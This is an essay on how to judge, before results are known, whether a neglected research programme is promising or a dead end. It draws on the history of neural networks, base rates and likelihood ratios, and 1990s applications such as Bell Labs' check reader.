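# How to tell promising neglected research programmes from dead ends in advance

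## What is being judged, and what happened to neural networks

A research programme is a line of work whose members keep a few core ideas and change the details around them. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos popularised the term. Funders and scientists have to choose among programmes before they know the results. A programme is neglected when it receives far less money and talent than rival approaches to the same problem. The neglect is often deserved, but neural networks are the best-known recent case where it was not. Most machine learning researchers had given up on them by the end of the 1990s, and they now underlie most of what people call AI.

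This history raises the question of how to judge a neglected programme using only the evidence available at the time. Someone deciding in 1999 where to send a doctoral student or a grant had test results, colleagues' opinions and the price of computers to go on. They did not yet know the outcome that makes it easy to explain now why neural networks won.

People who fund AI alignment face the same decision. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Some alignment agendas count as neglected because far more money and people go into experiments on existing models. The main ones are agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical work on what goal-directed reasoning is, and provable safety, which seeks mathematical guarantees about a system's behaviour.

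### Three kinds of dead end

A dead end is a programme that will not reach its stated goal with any inputs it could realistically get. Inputs are whatever the work needs to progress, such as computing power, data, proofs or expert labour. A programme can be a dead end in three ways, which can look much the same from outside.

A research programme's core idea may be wrong. The earliest neural networks, called perceptrons, had a single layer of adjustable connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that such a device cannot represent many simple functions, including "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. No amount of data or computing power could overcome this limit. But the proof applied only to single-layer networks and did not refute the broader idea that a machine should learn by adjusting weighted connections, so the verdict on the programme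 depended on which of its ideas one took to be the core.

A correct idea can also fail because its inputs never arrive. Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist who led the revival of neural networks, thinks this nearly describes the 1990s. In the lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues estimate that computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Later slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, give factors of millions for speed and thousands for data, counting from 1986. These are loose figures produced after the fact. Still, if chips had stopped improving in 1995, or if nobody had paid to label a million photographs, research on neural networks might have died even though the idea was correct.

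The remaining possibility is that a rival succeeds first. For decades researchers tried to make computers parse sentences using hand-written grammar rules and stores of background knowledge. A group at IBM instead trained statistical models on large amounts of text, and by about 1992 that approach had displaced the hand-written rules, according to *Between the Booms*, a historian's column in Communications of the ACM on AI in its unfashionable years. The columnist thinks the rule-writers would have failed anyway. That may be right, but few people keep working on a programme after a rival has won, so it becomes hard to tell whether the programme was mistaken or only beaten.

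An error in the core idea, a shortage of inputs and competition from a rival all produce disappointing results and departing staff, but each calls for different evidence. A suspected error needs a proof or an experiment, a shortage needs a forecast of input prices, and the threat from a rival can only be judged by examining the rival.

### Pursuing an idea and believing it

Deciding whether to work on an idea is different from deciding whether to believe it. The philosopher Larry Laudan insisted on this distinction, and Duerr and Fischer (2025) build a theory of scientific promise on it in *Rationally warranted promise*. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, which calls for strong evidence. Pursuing it means spending effort on it. For Peter Achinstein, a philosopher they quote, pursuit includes stating a hypothesis precisely, applying it to new areas, drawing out its consequences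 and testing them. It does not include taking a stand on whether the hypothesis is probable.

Duerr and Fischer take their framework from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who pointed out that hypotheses are plentiful but testing them takes time, energy and money. Choosing which to pursue is then an investment decision under uncertainty, in which one weighs the value and likelihood of the possible results against the effort of getting them. On this view, a funder should sometimes back a programme while believing that it will almost certainly fail. Suppose a programme would be worth 100 units if it succeeded, has a one in twenty chance of success and costs 2 units. Its expected return is 5 units, which is more than its cost. A safer programme with the same cost and an even chance of delivering 8 units has an expected return of 4, so it is a worse investment even though it is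 ten times as likely to succeed.

Such numbers are seldom available in real cases, and Duerr and Fischer do not expect them to be. They expect competent scientists to weigh an idea's likely virtues, such as its explanatory power or its coherence with other knowledge, consistently from case to case. Their standards for pursuit are looser in some respects than those for belief. An analogy or a rule of thumb is poor evidence that a theory is true, but can be a fair reason to spend a year on it. Two incompatible theories can both deserve pursuit, though nobody can sensibly accept both. In other respects the standards are stricter, since a well-supported idea may not merit pursuit if it offers nothing further to do.

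Some projects are useful whatever the result. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or excluded it. Duerr and Fischer cite arguments of this type, known as no-lose theorems. Such arguments are rare for neglected programmes. When an underfunded idea fails, it is often unclear whether the idea or the funding was at fault.

The philosopher Jamie Shaw, following Paul Feyerabend, objects that any standard for judging a programme comes from current knowledge, which the programme may itself overturn. If so, we can tell only in retrospect which programmes were worth pursuing. Work on neural networks overturned one standard that had counted against them. Sceptics held that training would get stuck in "local minima", settings of the network that no small change improves but that are far from the best available. Yann LeCun, one of the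 field's leaders, told Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* that in practice bad local minima turned out to be rare and larger networks were easier to train.

The blog essay *What Should We Do in Science?* offers a partial answer to Shaw's argument. The argument assumes that we need to foresee the content of future discoveries, but often we need less than that. Nobody knows whether fusion power will ever be commercial, yet we can judge whether a given fusion experiment is good enough to help settle the matter. The argument also assumes that science will change radically, which doesn't always happen. This reply seems right, and it leaves room for comparing research programmes, but it doesn't support claims to know in advance which one will succeed.

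### The basic machinery

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. A neural network is one kind of learning program, built from simple mathematical functions called neurons. Each neuron computes its output from a weighted average of its inputs. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. The weights start at random values, and training uses labelled examples to adjust them so that the right answer becomes more probable. The layers of neurons between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a network with many of them is called "deep".

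With one layer of weights the adjustment is straightforward. A weight in the middle of a deep network is harder, because it affects the output along many paths at once. Backpropagation is the standard solution. The program compares the network's output with the correct answer, which gives an error $E$. For each weight $w$ in the last layer it calculates the gradient $\partial E/\partial w$, the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed a little. The chain rule of calculus then yields the gradients one layer back from those already known, and the calculation moves backwards in this way to the first layer. Every weight takes a small step that reduces the error,

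$$w \leftarrow w - \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w},$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over thousands or billions of examples.

A convolutional network is a neural network designed mainly for images. It applies the same small feature detector, with the same weights, at many positions in the picture. A detector for vertical edges therefore works in the top left corner as well as in the middle, and there are far fewer weights to train. The network uses several types of detector, each with its own map of where its feature occurs. It often also merges the outputs from neighbouring positions, for instance by keeping the largest of four, so that a small shift of the object makes little difference.

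In the 1990s, many researchers moved to the support vector machine. As Hinton explains in a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, the method expands the raw input into a very large set of fixed features and learns only one layer of weights on top of them. In effect, it finds the boundary that separates two classes of examples with the widest possible margin, and does so efficiently. One can also describe the fixed features as similarity scores, each measuring how closely a new case matches one training example.

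Hinton, who sided with neural networks, concedes that support vector machines needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory. He also grants that they suited the data statisticians typically handle, which is noisy and has fewer than a hundred or so variables. But he objects that they cannot learn several layers of features, which he thinks images and speech require.

### From the perceptron to 2012

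Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell built the most famous early network, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s with US military funding. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Work on such devices continued through the 1960s until Minsky and Papert published the book containing their proof. Hinton says researchers took the book to mean that neural networks in general were nonsense, though Minsky and Papert had not claimed this in it. When he began his graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, people thought he was "just completely crazy". By the time AI entered the standard computer science curriculum in the 1980s, AI textbooks no longer covered neural networks.

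A way to train several layers already existed by then. The control theorists Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho had a linear version of backpropagation in 1969, and Paul Werbos published what was probably the first full version in his 1974 thesis. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams arrived at it independently in 1981, but dropped it for four years after getting poor results on the one problem they tried. Hinton went back to it in 1985 and found that it worked rather well. The paper that the three published in *Nature* in 1986 made the method widely known.

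Enthusiasm for neural networks followed. Hinton trained a network on 104 facts about family trees and tested it on eight more, and it formed its own internal representation of each person. Mitchell (2026), in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, chooses a self-driving vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University as the application of the decade. Dean Pomerleau's network received camera images of the road while a person drove, and after about five minutes it could steer on its own along that road and similar ones. It later covered roughly a hundred miles of highway between Pittsburgh and Erie.

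The decline is harder to date than the revival. Neural networks still looked new and exciting to computer scientists in the mid-1990s, according to Communications of the ACM, and the leading AI textbook of 1995 gave them one chapter out of 27. Researchers ran into trouble when they tried larger and more complex images, or "recurrent" networks, which process sequences. Extra hidden layers seemed to help little except in convolutional networks. In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, bet Larry Jackel, who ran a research group at Bell Labs, that by 2005 nobody would be using large networks trained with backpropagation. Jackel had bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why they worked, and both men lost their bets.

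According to Hinton and colleagues, most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. Some took up support vector machines, and many others moved to probabilistic models, which represent how likely one fact is given others. A graduate student who took Princeton's AI course in 2008, and later wrote the history in Understanding AI, came away thinking neural networks had become a backwater.

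The method stayed in use outside that community. Psychologists kept building models of the mind with it, companies used it to detect credit card fraud, and banks used it to read cheques. A few university groups also kept developing new kinds of network, including Hinton's in Toronto, LeCun's in New York, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Lugano. Neglect in this case meant that the method lost standing among the specialists best placed to improve it.

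The story usually ends in October 2012, when Hinton and two students announced that their convolutional network had won ImageNet, a photo-labelling contest, by a wide margin. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote in *Deep learning* that mainstream researchers had largely forsaken convolutional networks until then. A reply, *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, calls this misleading and points to a 2011 traffic-sign contest in which such networks, running on graphics chips, made half as many errors as people did. The dispute is partly about credit, but the 2011 result also gave anyone following that contest strong evidence a year before most of the field changed its mind.

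## Fixing the date and the starting odds

Before interpreting any signs about a programme, an observer has to fix the date of the judgement and estimate the base rate. The date matters because later documents tend to reflect the outcome. The base rate is the share of comparable programmes that succeed, which gives the starting odds before the observer considers anything particular to this one. Both steps are easy to skip with neural networks because everyone knows how they turned out.

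### Choosing a date

The rule is to pick a day and use only documents written before it. An observer on 31 March 1989, for example, had unusually good material, because DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for a national review of neural networks, and the final report had come out nine days earlier.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) describes work done from October 1987 to February 1988, when panels interviewed hundreds of researchers and heard about 250 presentations. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official who sponsored it, wrote in the foreword that neural networks would be the next major advance in computing. The study's director, Bernard Widrow of Stanford, had built early networks but was more guarded. He thought that extravagant claims had made the work controversial, and that the field still had to show it could solve important problems better than other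 methods. The physicist Richard Feynman, who spoke to the panels, asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew that, and how well other techniques did the same job. In one project under review, a network learned to distinguish ten vowels spoken by 67 people, with an error rate equal to that of the best conventional method.

The panels also concluded that hardware was holding back important applications, and warned that without better machines the field would "drift off into the wilderness" again. But they expected that within five or six years chips would be able to store about ten billion connections and process a trillion a second, so they foresaw no major hardware bottleneck if development was balanced. Their general conclusions mention weak hardware and a lack of funding, but not a shortage of training data. The rule excludes Hinton's later estimate of how far computers and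 datasets fell short.

In late 1988, Pennisi's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reported that the study had suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years. A later account, *Military Funding*, puts the proposal at $390 million. DARPA committed much less. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), the agency would spend $33 million over 17 months and look at the results before deciding on more. That is about $23 million a year, under half the proposed rate. Someone who remembers only the proposal will overestimate how confident the government was, because DARPA was still paying to find out whether the idea worked.

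Hindsight can also enter through material added when an old document is republished. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* reprints a February 1989 article by Naomi Freundlich with a modern introduction. The introduction credits her with one of the best accounts of what was about to happen in AI, and adds that the missing ingredient in 1989 was data. Only the original article is admissible as evidence of what was known then. Freundlich attributes the revival to cheap memory, faster computers and better learning rules, and counts more than 100 companies at work. She also reports a DARPA projection that within five years artificial networks could approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system, enough to detect stealth aircraft and watch battlefields.

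Neural networks do not appear to have been a neglected programme in March 1989. A conference in San Diego had drawn about 2,000 people, and DARPA had received almost 300 position papers after calling for them. Ten years later, most machine learning researchers had abandoned the method. Any judgement of whether the programme was promising therefore needs a date, because 1989 and 1999 call for different answers. Lupo's forecast has a related defect. He gave no deadline, so one can score it as a failure in 1999 or as a success after 2012.

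### The bet of 1995

The bet between Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik had deadlines. Written bets like it are rare. In *Betting on Bets*, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker describe asking AI researchers for scientific bets to print in a magazine column. Everyone liked the idea, but hardly anyone sent a bet.

Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a mathematical theory of large networks, with stated conditions and bounds. Vapnik added the condition that Vapnik would still win if he worked out the theory himself. He also bet that nobody would be using such networks by 2005.

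Jackel and Vapnik had the same information, but it did not settle what would happen next. Vapnik worked in Jackel's department at Bell Labs, in an office near Yann LeCun's, as LeCun recalls in KDnuggets' *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (2014). In the year of the bet, *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (1995), by Le Cun, Jackel, Vapnik and colleagues, compared methods for recognising handwritten digits.

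Slides from December 2007, after both deadlines, show why each man lost. In *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun (2007) listed recent convolutional networks that misread 0.8% or less of a standard set of handwritten digits, against 1.4% for a support vector machine. People were plainly still using the networks, so Vapnik had lost his half. LeCun also conceded that the usual way of training them had no good theoretical guarantees, so the theory Jackel had predicted was still missing seven years after his deadline.

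Hinton, who has shown the signed document in a lecture, thinks both men misjudged the obstacle and that it was a shortage of inputs, not the missing theory. He made this diagnosis later, but part of it could have been made in 1995, because the DARPA panels had already complained about hardware.

The wording of the bet also limits what we can learn from it. Vapnik could win only if everyone stopped using large networks, so one laboratory still using them was enough for him to lose. He was much closer to right about the field as a whole, most of which had moved on to other methods by 2005. Neither half of the bet covered whether networks would overtake their rivals once they had more data and faster machines, which is what a funder would most have wanted to know.

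It is hard to establish even how researchers viewed neural networks in 1995. The statistician Breiman (1995) complained that networks trained with backpropagation were machine learning's "current panacea", meaning a fad that people applied to everything. In his counterexample, a neural network had correctly classified 95% of a set of images of healthy and diseased bones, and crude runs of an older decision-tree method got 96%. A reader of Breiman would have thought neural networks overfunded at about the time when, according to the usual history, they were slipping into neglect.

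### Why the comparison needs failures

Even with the date fixed, the choice of cases can mislead just as badly. Suppose an observer studies only neural networks and a few other famous comebacks. Any feature they share, such as a small group of loyal researchers whom the establishment ignored, will look like a sign of promise, because the sample contains no failures that could count against it. This error is called selection on the outcome. The remedy is to check how often the feature also appears in failures, in this case other AI programmes that attracted believers and money but achieved little.

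Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, describes his company's "detector", a program that searches PubMed, a database of some 40 million biomedical records, for topics about to grow. Using records from before each date it assesses, the detector puts the rise of sofosbuvir, a drug that cures hepatitis C, at July 2011. Only eight records mentioned the molecule then, all under a code name, and US regulators approved it 29 months later. Gracia himself says, however, that a case chosen for its fame "demonstrates nothing".

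He then ran the test with failures included, comparing the strength of early signals in 109 molecules that had survived and 16 that had failed. A randomly chosen survivor had a stronger signal than a randomly chosen failure 49.6% of the time, when chance would give 50%. When he matched the pairs by company, period and chemistry, the figure fell to 41.3%. With only 16 failures, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval around the first figure runs from about 35% to 65%, so there could still be a modest effect. But given these results, the early signal for sofosbuvir was not a reason to expect it to succeed.

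### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with a sign, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Write $S$ for success, $F$ for failure and $E$ for the sign. Then

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(F\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid F)}.$$

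The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds after we have seen the sign. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which come from the base rate. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the sign appears in programmes that succeed than in those that fail.

Suppose 2% of comparable programmes succeed, and a certain sign appears in 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds of about 0.020 by 3 gives 0.061, which raises the probability of success from 2% to roughly 6%. If the sign also appears in 90% of the failures, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 2%. Someone who studies only successes can't calculate the ratio, because they never learn how often the sign appears in failures. One can multiply the ratios for several signs only if the signs don't partly reflect the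 same fact.

Gracia calls a topic a champion if, three years after the forecast, it has at least 100 records a year and at least three times as many as in the year before the forecast. A topic fails if its yearly number of records has dropped by 30% or more. Of all the topics he tracked, 1.4% became champions and 9.4% failed.

The detector first narrows these topics to a pool of eligible candidates and then lists twenty a year. For 2017 to 2022 that makes 120 places. Random draws from the eligible pool would have filled 26.7 of them with champions on average, or 22.3%. The detector's own lists had 85 champions, or 70.8%. The likelihood ratio for being on the list is therefore

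$$\frac{85/35}{26.7/93.3}\approx\frac{2.43}{0.286}\approx 8.5.$$

Suppose a sign of the same strength appeared in a population where only 1.4% succeed. It would raise the odds of success from 0.0142 to about 0.12, a probability of 11%. Success would still be improbable in this group, and only the lower base rate would explain why the same evidence makes it likely in the other.

The 11% is only an illustration, since a ratio measured in one population may not hold in another. It also does not describe the detector's performance on all tracked topics. The detector first selects an eligible pool, and that step alone raises the odds about twentyfold before the ranking begins. Anyone who quotes a success rate should therefore say which pool it came from. A funder who considers only proposals that have passed expert review starts with better odds than one who considers every idea in circulation.

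Gracia also tried some simple public methods on all the tracked topics, again with 120 places each.

| How the topics were chosen | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Most records in the previous year | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Sudden bursts of activity | 45 | 10 |

Fast recent growth is a sign that a topic is about to move a long way, in either direction. Picking topics by recent growth finds twelve times as many champions as picking by chance, but also more than four times as many failures. An observer who counted only the champions would mistake fast growth for a sign of promise.

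Grants were a weak sign of which topics would become champions. For each of eight research funders, Gracia took up to twenty eligible topics a year, choosing those named in the most grants. Depending on the funder, between 20.8% and 35.8% of these topics became champions, against 22.3% by chance, so the likelihood ratio was at most about 1.9. He matched topics to grants by exact name, which may be unfair to funders, because applicants often describe a subject without using the name it later acquires. Funders are also not trying to pick the literatures that will grow fastest.

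### How far to trust the sealed-bets figures

The arithmetic is sound, but the likelihood ratio of 8.5 rests on weak evidence. Gracia has a financial interest in Loxyn, the company that owns the detector and sells its lists. He spent months developing the detector on the 2017 to 2022 topics, knowing how they had turned out. The company keeps the method secret, so outsiders can't rebuild it. There is less independent evidence, and it supports a lower ratio. Khanbayov and Kurban, whose work Gracia summarises, fixed their criteria for AI topics in advance and got 27% right against a base rate of 13.5%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4.

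Gracia acknowledges how easily later information can affect a test. He once validated a revision of the detector using data that ran to 2025 for every year's list, so the results for candidates from 2021 reflected the later collapse of COVID-19 research. When he reran the test without the later data, the revision did far worse than the version it was meant to improve. Database indexing can introduce hindsight more subtly. PubMed's indexers attached a subject heading created in 2019 to articles from 2006, so a search under the modern name can make a field look older and more coherent than it seemed to people at the time.

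Base rates change over time too. The share of tracked topics that failed rose from 3.6% for the 2017 lists to 15.8% for the 2022 lists, while the share of champions halved. Base rates also depend on the definition of success. If a champion must reach 200 records instead of 100, random draws from the eligible pool yield 11.3 champions instead of 26.7.

Gracia's definition is the largest obstacle to using these figures for research programmes. He measures growth in publications, and accepts that a fashion can meet it. Neural networks would probably have done well by this measure in 1988, when they had crowded conferences and a new journal, but within about ten years most machine learning researchers had dropped them. Researchers in a programme can also publish more every year without getting any nearer to its goal.

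Gracia has begun a fairer test by sealing six lists of twenty topics each. He published a cryptographic fingerprint of each list, which proves that the list existed on a given date without revealing its contents. Five lists are due to be checked in early 2029 and the sixth in early 2030. Only two of the six were produced with exactly the program behind the 85 champions, and he sealed one of these two lists fifteen months after its cut-off date, when the next year's literature already existed. He has promised that if the lists do no better than chance, he will publish the earlier results as an artefact of hindsight.

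## What working applications such as check readers showed

A working application is the easiest sign of promise for an outsider to observe, because seeing that it works requires no knowledge of the theory behind it. In the 1990s, one of the best examples for neural networks was an AT&T Bell Labs system that read the amounts on bank checks. It grew out of experiments on reading handwritten zip codes.

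### The zip code experiments

The Bell Labs group built its first zip code reader before Yann LeCun's convolutional network was available. Denker, Gardner and colleagues (1988), in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, combined classical techniques with neural-network methods and chose the weights in the first few layers by hand. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, used backpropagation to set every weight. They trained the network on 7,291 handwritten digits from mail handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York, and kept another 2,007 for testing. They also added some printed digits to both sets.

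The network had 98,442 connections, but many shared weights, so training had to set only 2,578 values. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 3.4% of the test digits. All the mistakes were on handwritten digits, so the error rate for those alone was about 4.6%.

A post office cares less about the raw error rate than about how many items it must pass to a human to keep mistakes rare. The network had one output for each digit. The group rejected an image if the highest output was too low, if the runner-up was too high, or if the two were too close together. Rejecting the most doubtful 9% of handwritten digits cut the error rate on the rest to 1%. That figure somewhat understates the error rate to expect on new images, because the group chose the cut-offs using the test images. If rejections were independent, the network would accept all five digits in only about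 62% of zip codes.

Postal Service contractors had already found the zip code on each envelope and cut it into single digits, and Le Cun and colleagues acknowledged that some of this work was very hard. Faulty cuts caused about half of the network's errors, and wrong labels caused another quarter. The network was also hard to compare with its rivals, because the Postal Service had asked the group not to distribute its digits. Other laboratories received whole zip codes and cut them up themselves, often by hand. In their 1995 comparison of methods, Le Cun and colleagues admitted that this left no common database on which to compare systems meaningfully.

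### How the check reader worked

A machine that reads checks has to find the amount as well as recognise the digits. On business checks the amount is usually printed and easy to read, but there is no standard layout. On personal checks it is in a predictable place but handwritten. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that delays each decision as long as possible, keeping many possible readings and penalising each one for whatever looks wrong with it.

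1. The program marks every rectangle on the check that might contain the amount. It has to consider several, because the date and the check number are also strings of digits. A rectangle of an unlikely size or in an unlikely place gets a higher penalty.
2. It cuts the contents of each rectangle into pieces of ink, deliberately making more cuts than it needs. One piece may be a whole character or part of one, so the program keeps all the plausible ways of grouping neighbouring pieces.
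3. A convolutional network called LeNet-5 examines each group of pieces. It gives a penalty for each of 95 printable characters, and one more for the possibility that the group isn't a character at all.
4. A grammar of valid amounts removes sequences that nobody would write on a check.
5. The program adds up the penalties for each remaining reading and picks the reading with the lowest total.

It also needs to know when to give up. In an earlier description of the system, Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, turn the penalties into a probability. If $P_r$ is the total penalty of reading $r$ and $P^*$ is the lowest total, the confidence in the chosen reading is

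$$c=\frac{e^{-P^*}}{\sum_r e^{-P_r}}.$$

If only two readings of a check remain, with penalties of 1 and 3, the confidence in the better one is about 88%. If the penalties are 1 and 1.2, it is only 55%, and the check should probably go to a human operator.

The group first trained the network on 500,000 images of single characters, then trained the system on images of whole checks labelled only with the correct amount. They could do this because they had built the penalties from functions with gradients, so backpropagation could run through the chain of steps. Training on whole checks was the most original part of the design, but in the version they tested it adjusted only a small subset of the parameters, and LeCun and colleagues concede that it made little difference to the results.

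### Accuracy and volume

The bank had decided that the system would be worth buying if it could read half of the checks with less than 1% error, leaving the rest to clerks. It was one of the first systems to reach that level on a realistic mixture of checks.

| Test | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and personal checks, reported in 1997 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 646 machine-printed business checks, previous system | 68% | 31% | 1% |
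| The same 646 checks, new system, reported in 1998 | 82% | 17% | 1% |

The 82% applies only to business checks that software had classified as machine-printed, so it is weak evidence about handwriting. The error rates are shares of all checks, including rejected checks. On the mixed set, about 2% of the amounts the machine accepted were wrong.

Early reports of how many checks the system read differ by a factor of about thirty. In 1997, Le Cun and colleagues wrote that it had gone into use at one bank in June 1996 and had read millions of checks a month since then. In their 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues give millions per month in the introduction but millions per day in the abstract and results, also counting from June 1996. Volume may well have grown as more banks installed the system, but the two rates can't both be right for the whole period.

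Biographies of LeCun often include the later claim that the system read 10% or more of all checks in the United States. The Federal Reserve has estimated that Americans wrote about 50 billion checks in 1995, or some 137 million a day, so 10% would be nearly 14 million a day. Five million a day would be under 4%, and five million a month about 0.1%. The 10% figure may be right for some later year, but an observer in 1998 could not have used it. Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* dates widespread adoption of the zip code network to the early 1990s, years before the first bank installed the check reader.

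### A rival that read digits almost as well

The 1998 paper also contained the best reason to doubt that the check reader showed much about neural networks in particular. LeCun and colleagues compared many methods on MNIST, a database of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images that they had assembled from digits handwritten by Census Bureau employees and high-school students.

| Method | Test error |
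|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbour (copies the label of the most similar training images) | 5.0% |
| Ordinary network with 300 hidden neurons | 4.7% |
| Support vector machine, standard | 1.4% |
| Support vector machine, Cortes and Vapnik's version | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, also trained on distorted copies of the images | 0.8% |
| Support vector machine, best variant | 0.8% |
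| Three smaller convolutional networks combined, with distorted copies | 0.7% |

The uncertainty in these figures is about 0.1 percentage points, or ten test images. The best support vector machine was therefore level with LeNet-5 and barely distinguishable from the overall winner. The machine's inventor had told the group privately about its 0.8% result. LeCun and colleagues nonetheless wrote in their abstract that convolutional networks "outperform all other techniques". In his 2007 slides, LeCun used a figure of 1.4% for support vector machines, although they had already achieved a better result by 1998.

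The trend was also worrying for anyone backing neural networks. In the 1995 comparison, a support vector machine took about two seconds to recognise a digit on a workstation, against 0.04 seconds for LeNet-5, and needed roughly 45 times as much memory. By 1998 Christopher Burges had developed a version that took only about 60% more computation than LeNet-5, with an error rate of 1.1%. The standard support vector machine made no use of the fact that its input was an image, and would have done just as well if someone had shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. A general method only a few years old had nearly caught up with an image-specific method that the same laboratory had been improving since 1989.

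A working application is evidence for one research programme over a rival only if it would have been less likely had the rival been the better bet. By 1998, success at recognising single digits did not meet this condition. The check reader showed that a program trained on many labelled examples could do work that banks would pay for, but supporters of support vector machines also believed this.

LeCun and colleagues replied that benchmark digits are clean and centred, whereas a check reader must handle stray marks and badly cut characters. They estimated that LeNet-5 could read characters from about half to twice their normal size, or rotated by up to 30 degrees. They also forecast, in 1995 and again in 1998, that the networks' advantage would grow as training databases grew. That forecast distinguished the two programmes, but testing it requires a learning curve, which plots a system's error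 against the amount of training data.

### Driving, backgammon and card fraud

Other applications from the same period looked just as impressive. One was ALVINN, the neural network that steered Dean Pomerleau's vehicle on the highway. In 1995, Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States in a vehicle that steered itself for about 98% of the way. But they used a different program, RALPH, which found the road by matching patterns in the camera image and did not use a neural network.

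Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed TD-Gammon, a network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. At each position it estimated its chance of winning, then adjusted that estimate towards its estimate one move later. Tesauro reported in 1995 that after 1.5 million practice games, TD-Gammon lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

Banks also used neural networks to detect credit card fraud. In 1994 Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly described a network they had trained on a card issuer's past transactions and tested on the following two months. It caught about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the existing rules, with a twentieth of the false alarms. Mellon Bank put it into service.

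### Four questions to ask of any application

These cases differ a good deal in how much they say about neural networks as a research programme. Four questions help to tell them apart:

- Does the success depend on the programme's core idea?
- Does it beat the best rival?
- Did users who could walk away test it?
- Does it get better with more inputs, or is it confined to one niche?

The check reader depended only partly on the core idea. LeNet-5 learned its own features, as the idea's supporters said networks should, but hand-written rules located the amount and proposed where to cut it into characters. LeCun and colleagues attribute the rise from 68% to 82% to three causes: a bigger network trained on more data, better use of the grammar, and a design that made the rules easier to adjust. They don't say how much each contributed. The cleanest way to find out would have been to replace LeNet-5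 with a support vector machine and run the same checks again.

Researchers can easily compare a new method with the wrong rival. Ghosh and Reilly compared their network with a set of rules, so their result is good evidence for learning from data but weaker evidence that neural networks are better than other statistical methods. ALVINN had a stronger rival, RALPH, and ALVINN's own inventor switched to it. LeCun and colleagues report, without giving figures or naming the competitors, that systems integrators tested the check reader in 1995 and found it better than other commercial readers.

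Adoption is also stronger evidence when the customer is independent of the developer. NCR, which built the check reader into its machines, was a subsidiary of AT&T when the work began, so its decision to adopt the system is weak evidence. The banks' decision is stronger evidence, since they had stated their threshold and could have gone on paying clerks. TD-Gammon was judged independently by expert backgammon players, some of whom chose to change their opening moves after studying its play.

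When LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and then 60,000 images of digits, its error kept falling. Adding 540,000 distorted copies reduced it again, from 0.95% to 0.8%. TD-Gammon also improved with more games, but researchers who tried similar methods on chess and Go in the 1990s got much weaker results. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both games from self-play, using far more computing power and a search through possible moves, although the earlier results had justified seeing TD-Gammon as only a backgammon program. So a method that looks confined to one niche may only be short of inputs such as data or computing power, and the application alone can't show whether it is.

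### Dead ends sell products too

Many programmes that never reached their goal also produced something people would pay for. Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, had paying customers. Even the single-layer learning machines of the 1960s found a use. LeCun recalls in an interview with Mitchell in *Machine Learning* that Bernard Widrow renamed his work "adaptive filters" when the perceptron lost favour, and that it became an essential part of modems. A single layer of weights was still a dead end as a route to artificial intelligence. A programme can sell a product if its method does just one task well enough, and a method with a wrong core idea can often do that.

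Invented figures can illustrate how much the four questions matter. Suppose that 60% of successful programmes and 40% of failed ones have a paying customer within ten years. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so having a customer raises a 2% chance of success to only 3%. If 30% of the successes and 5% of the failures have an application that does well on all four questions, the ratio is 6, and such an application raises the same 2% to 11%. I have no real counts, but doing well on the questions is probably stronger evidence than having a customer, because each question rules out some of the ways a failing programme can produce a product.

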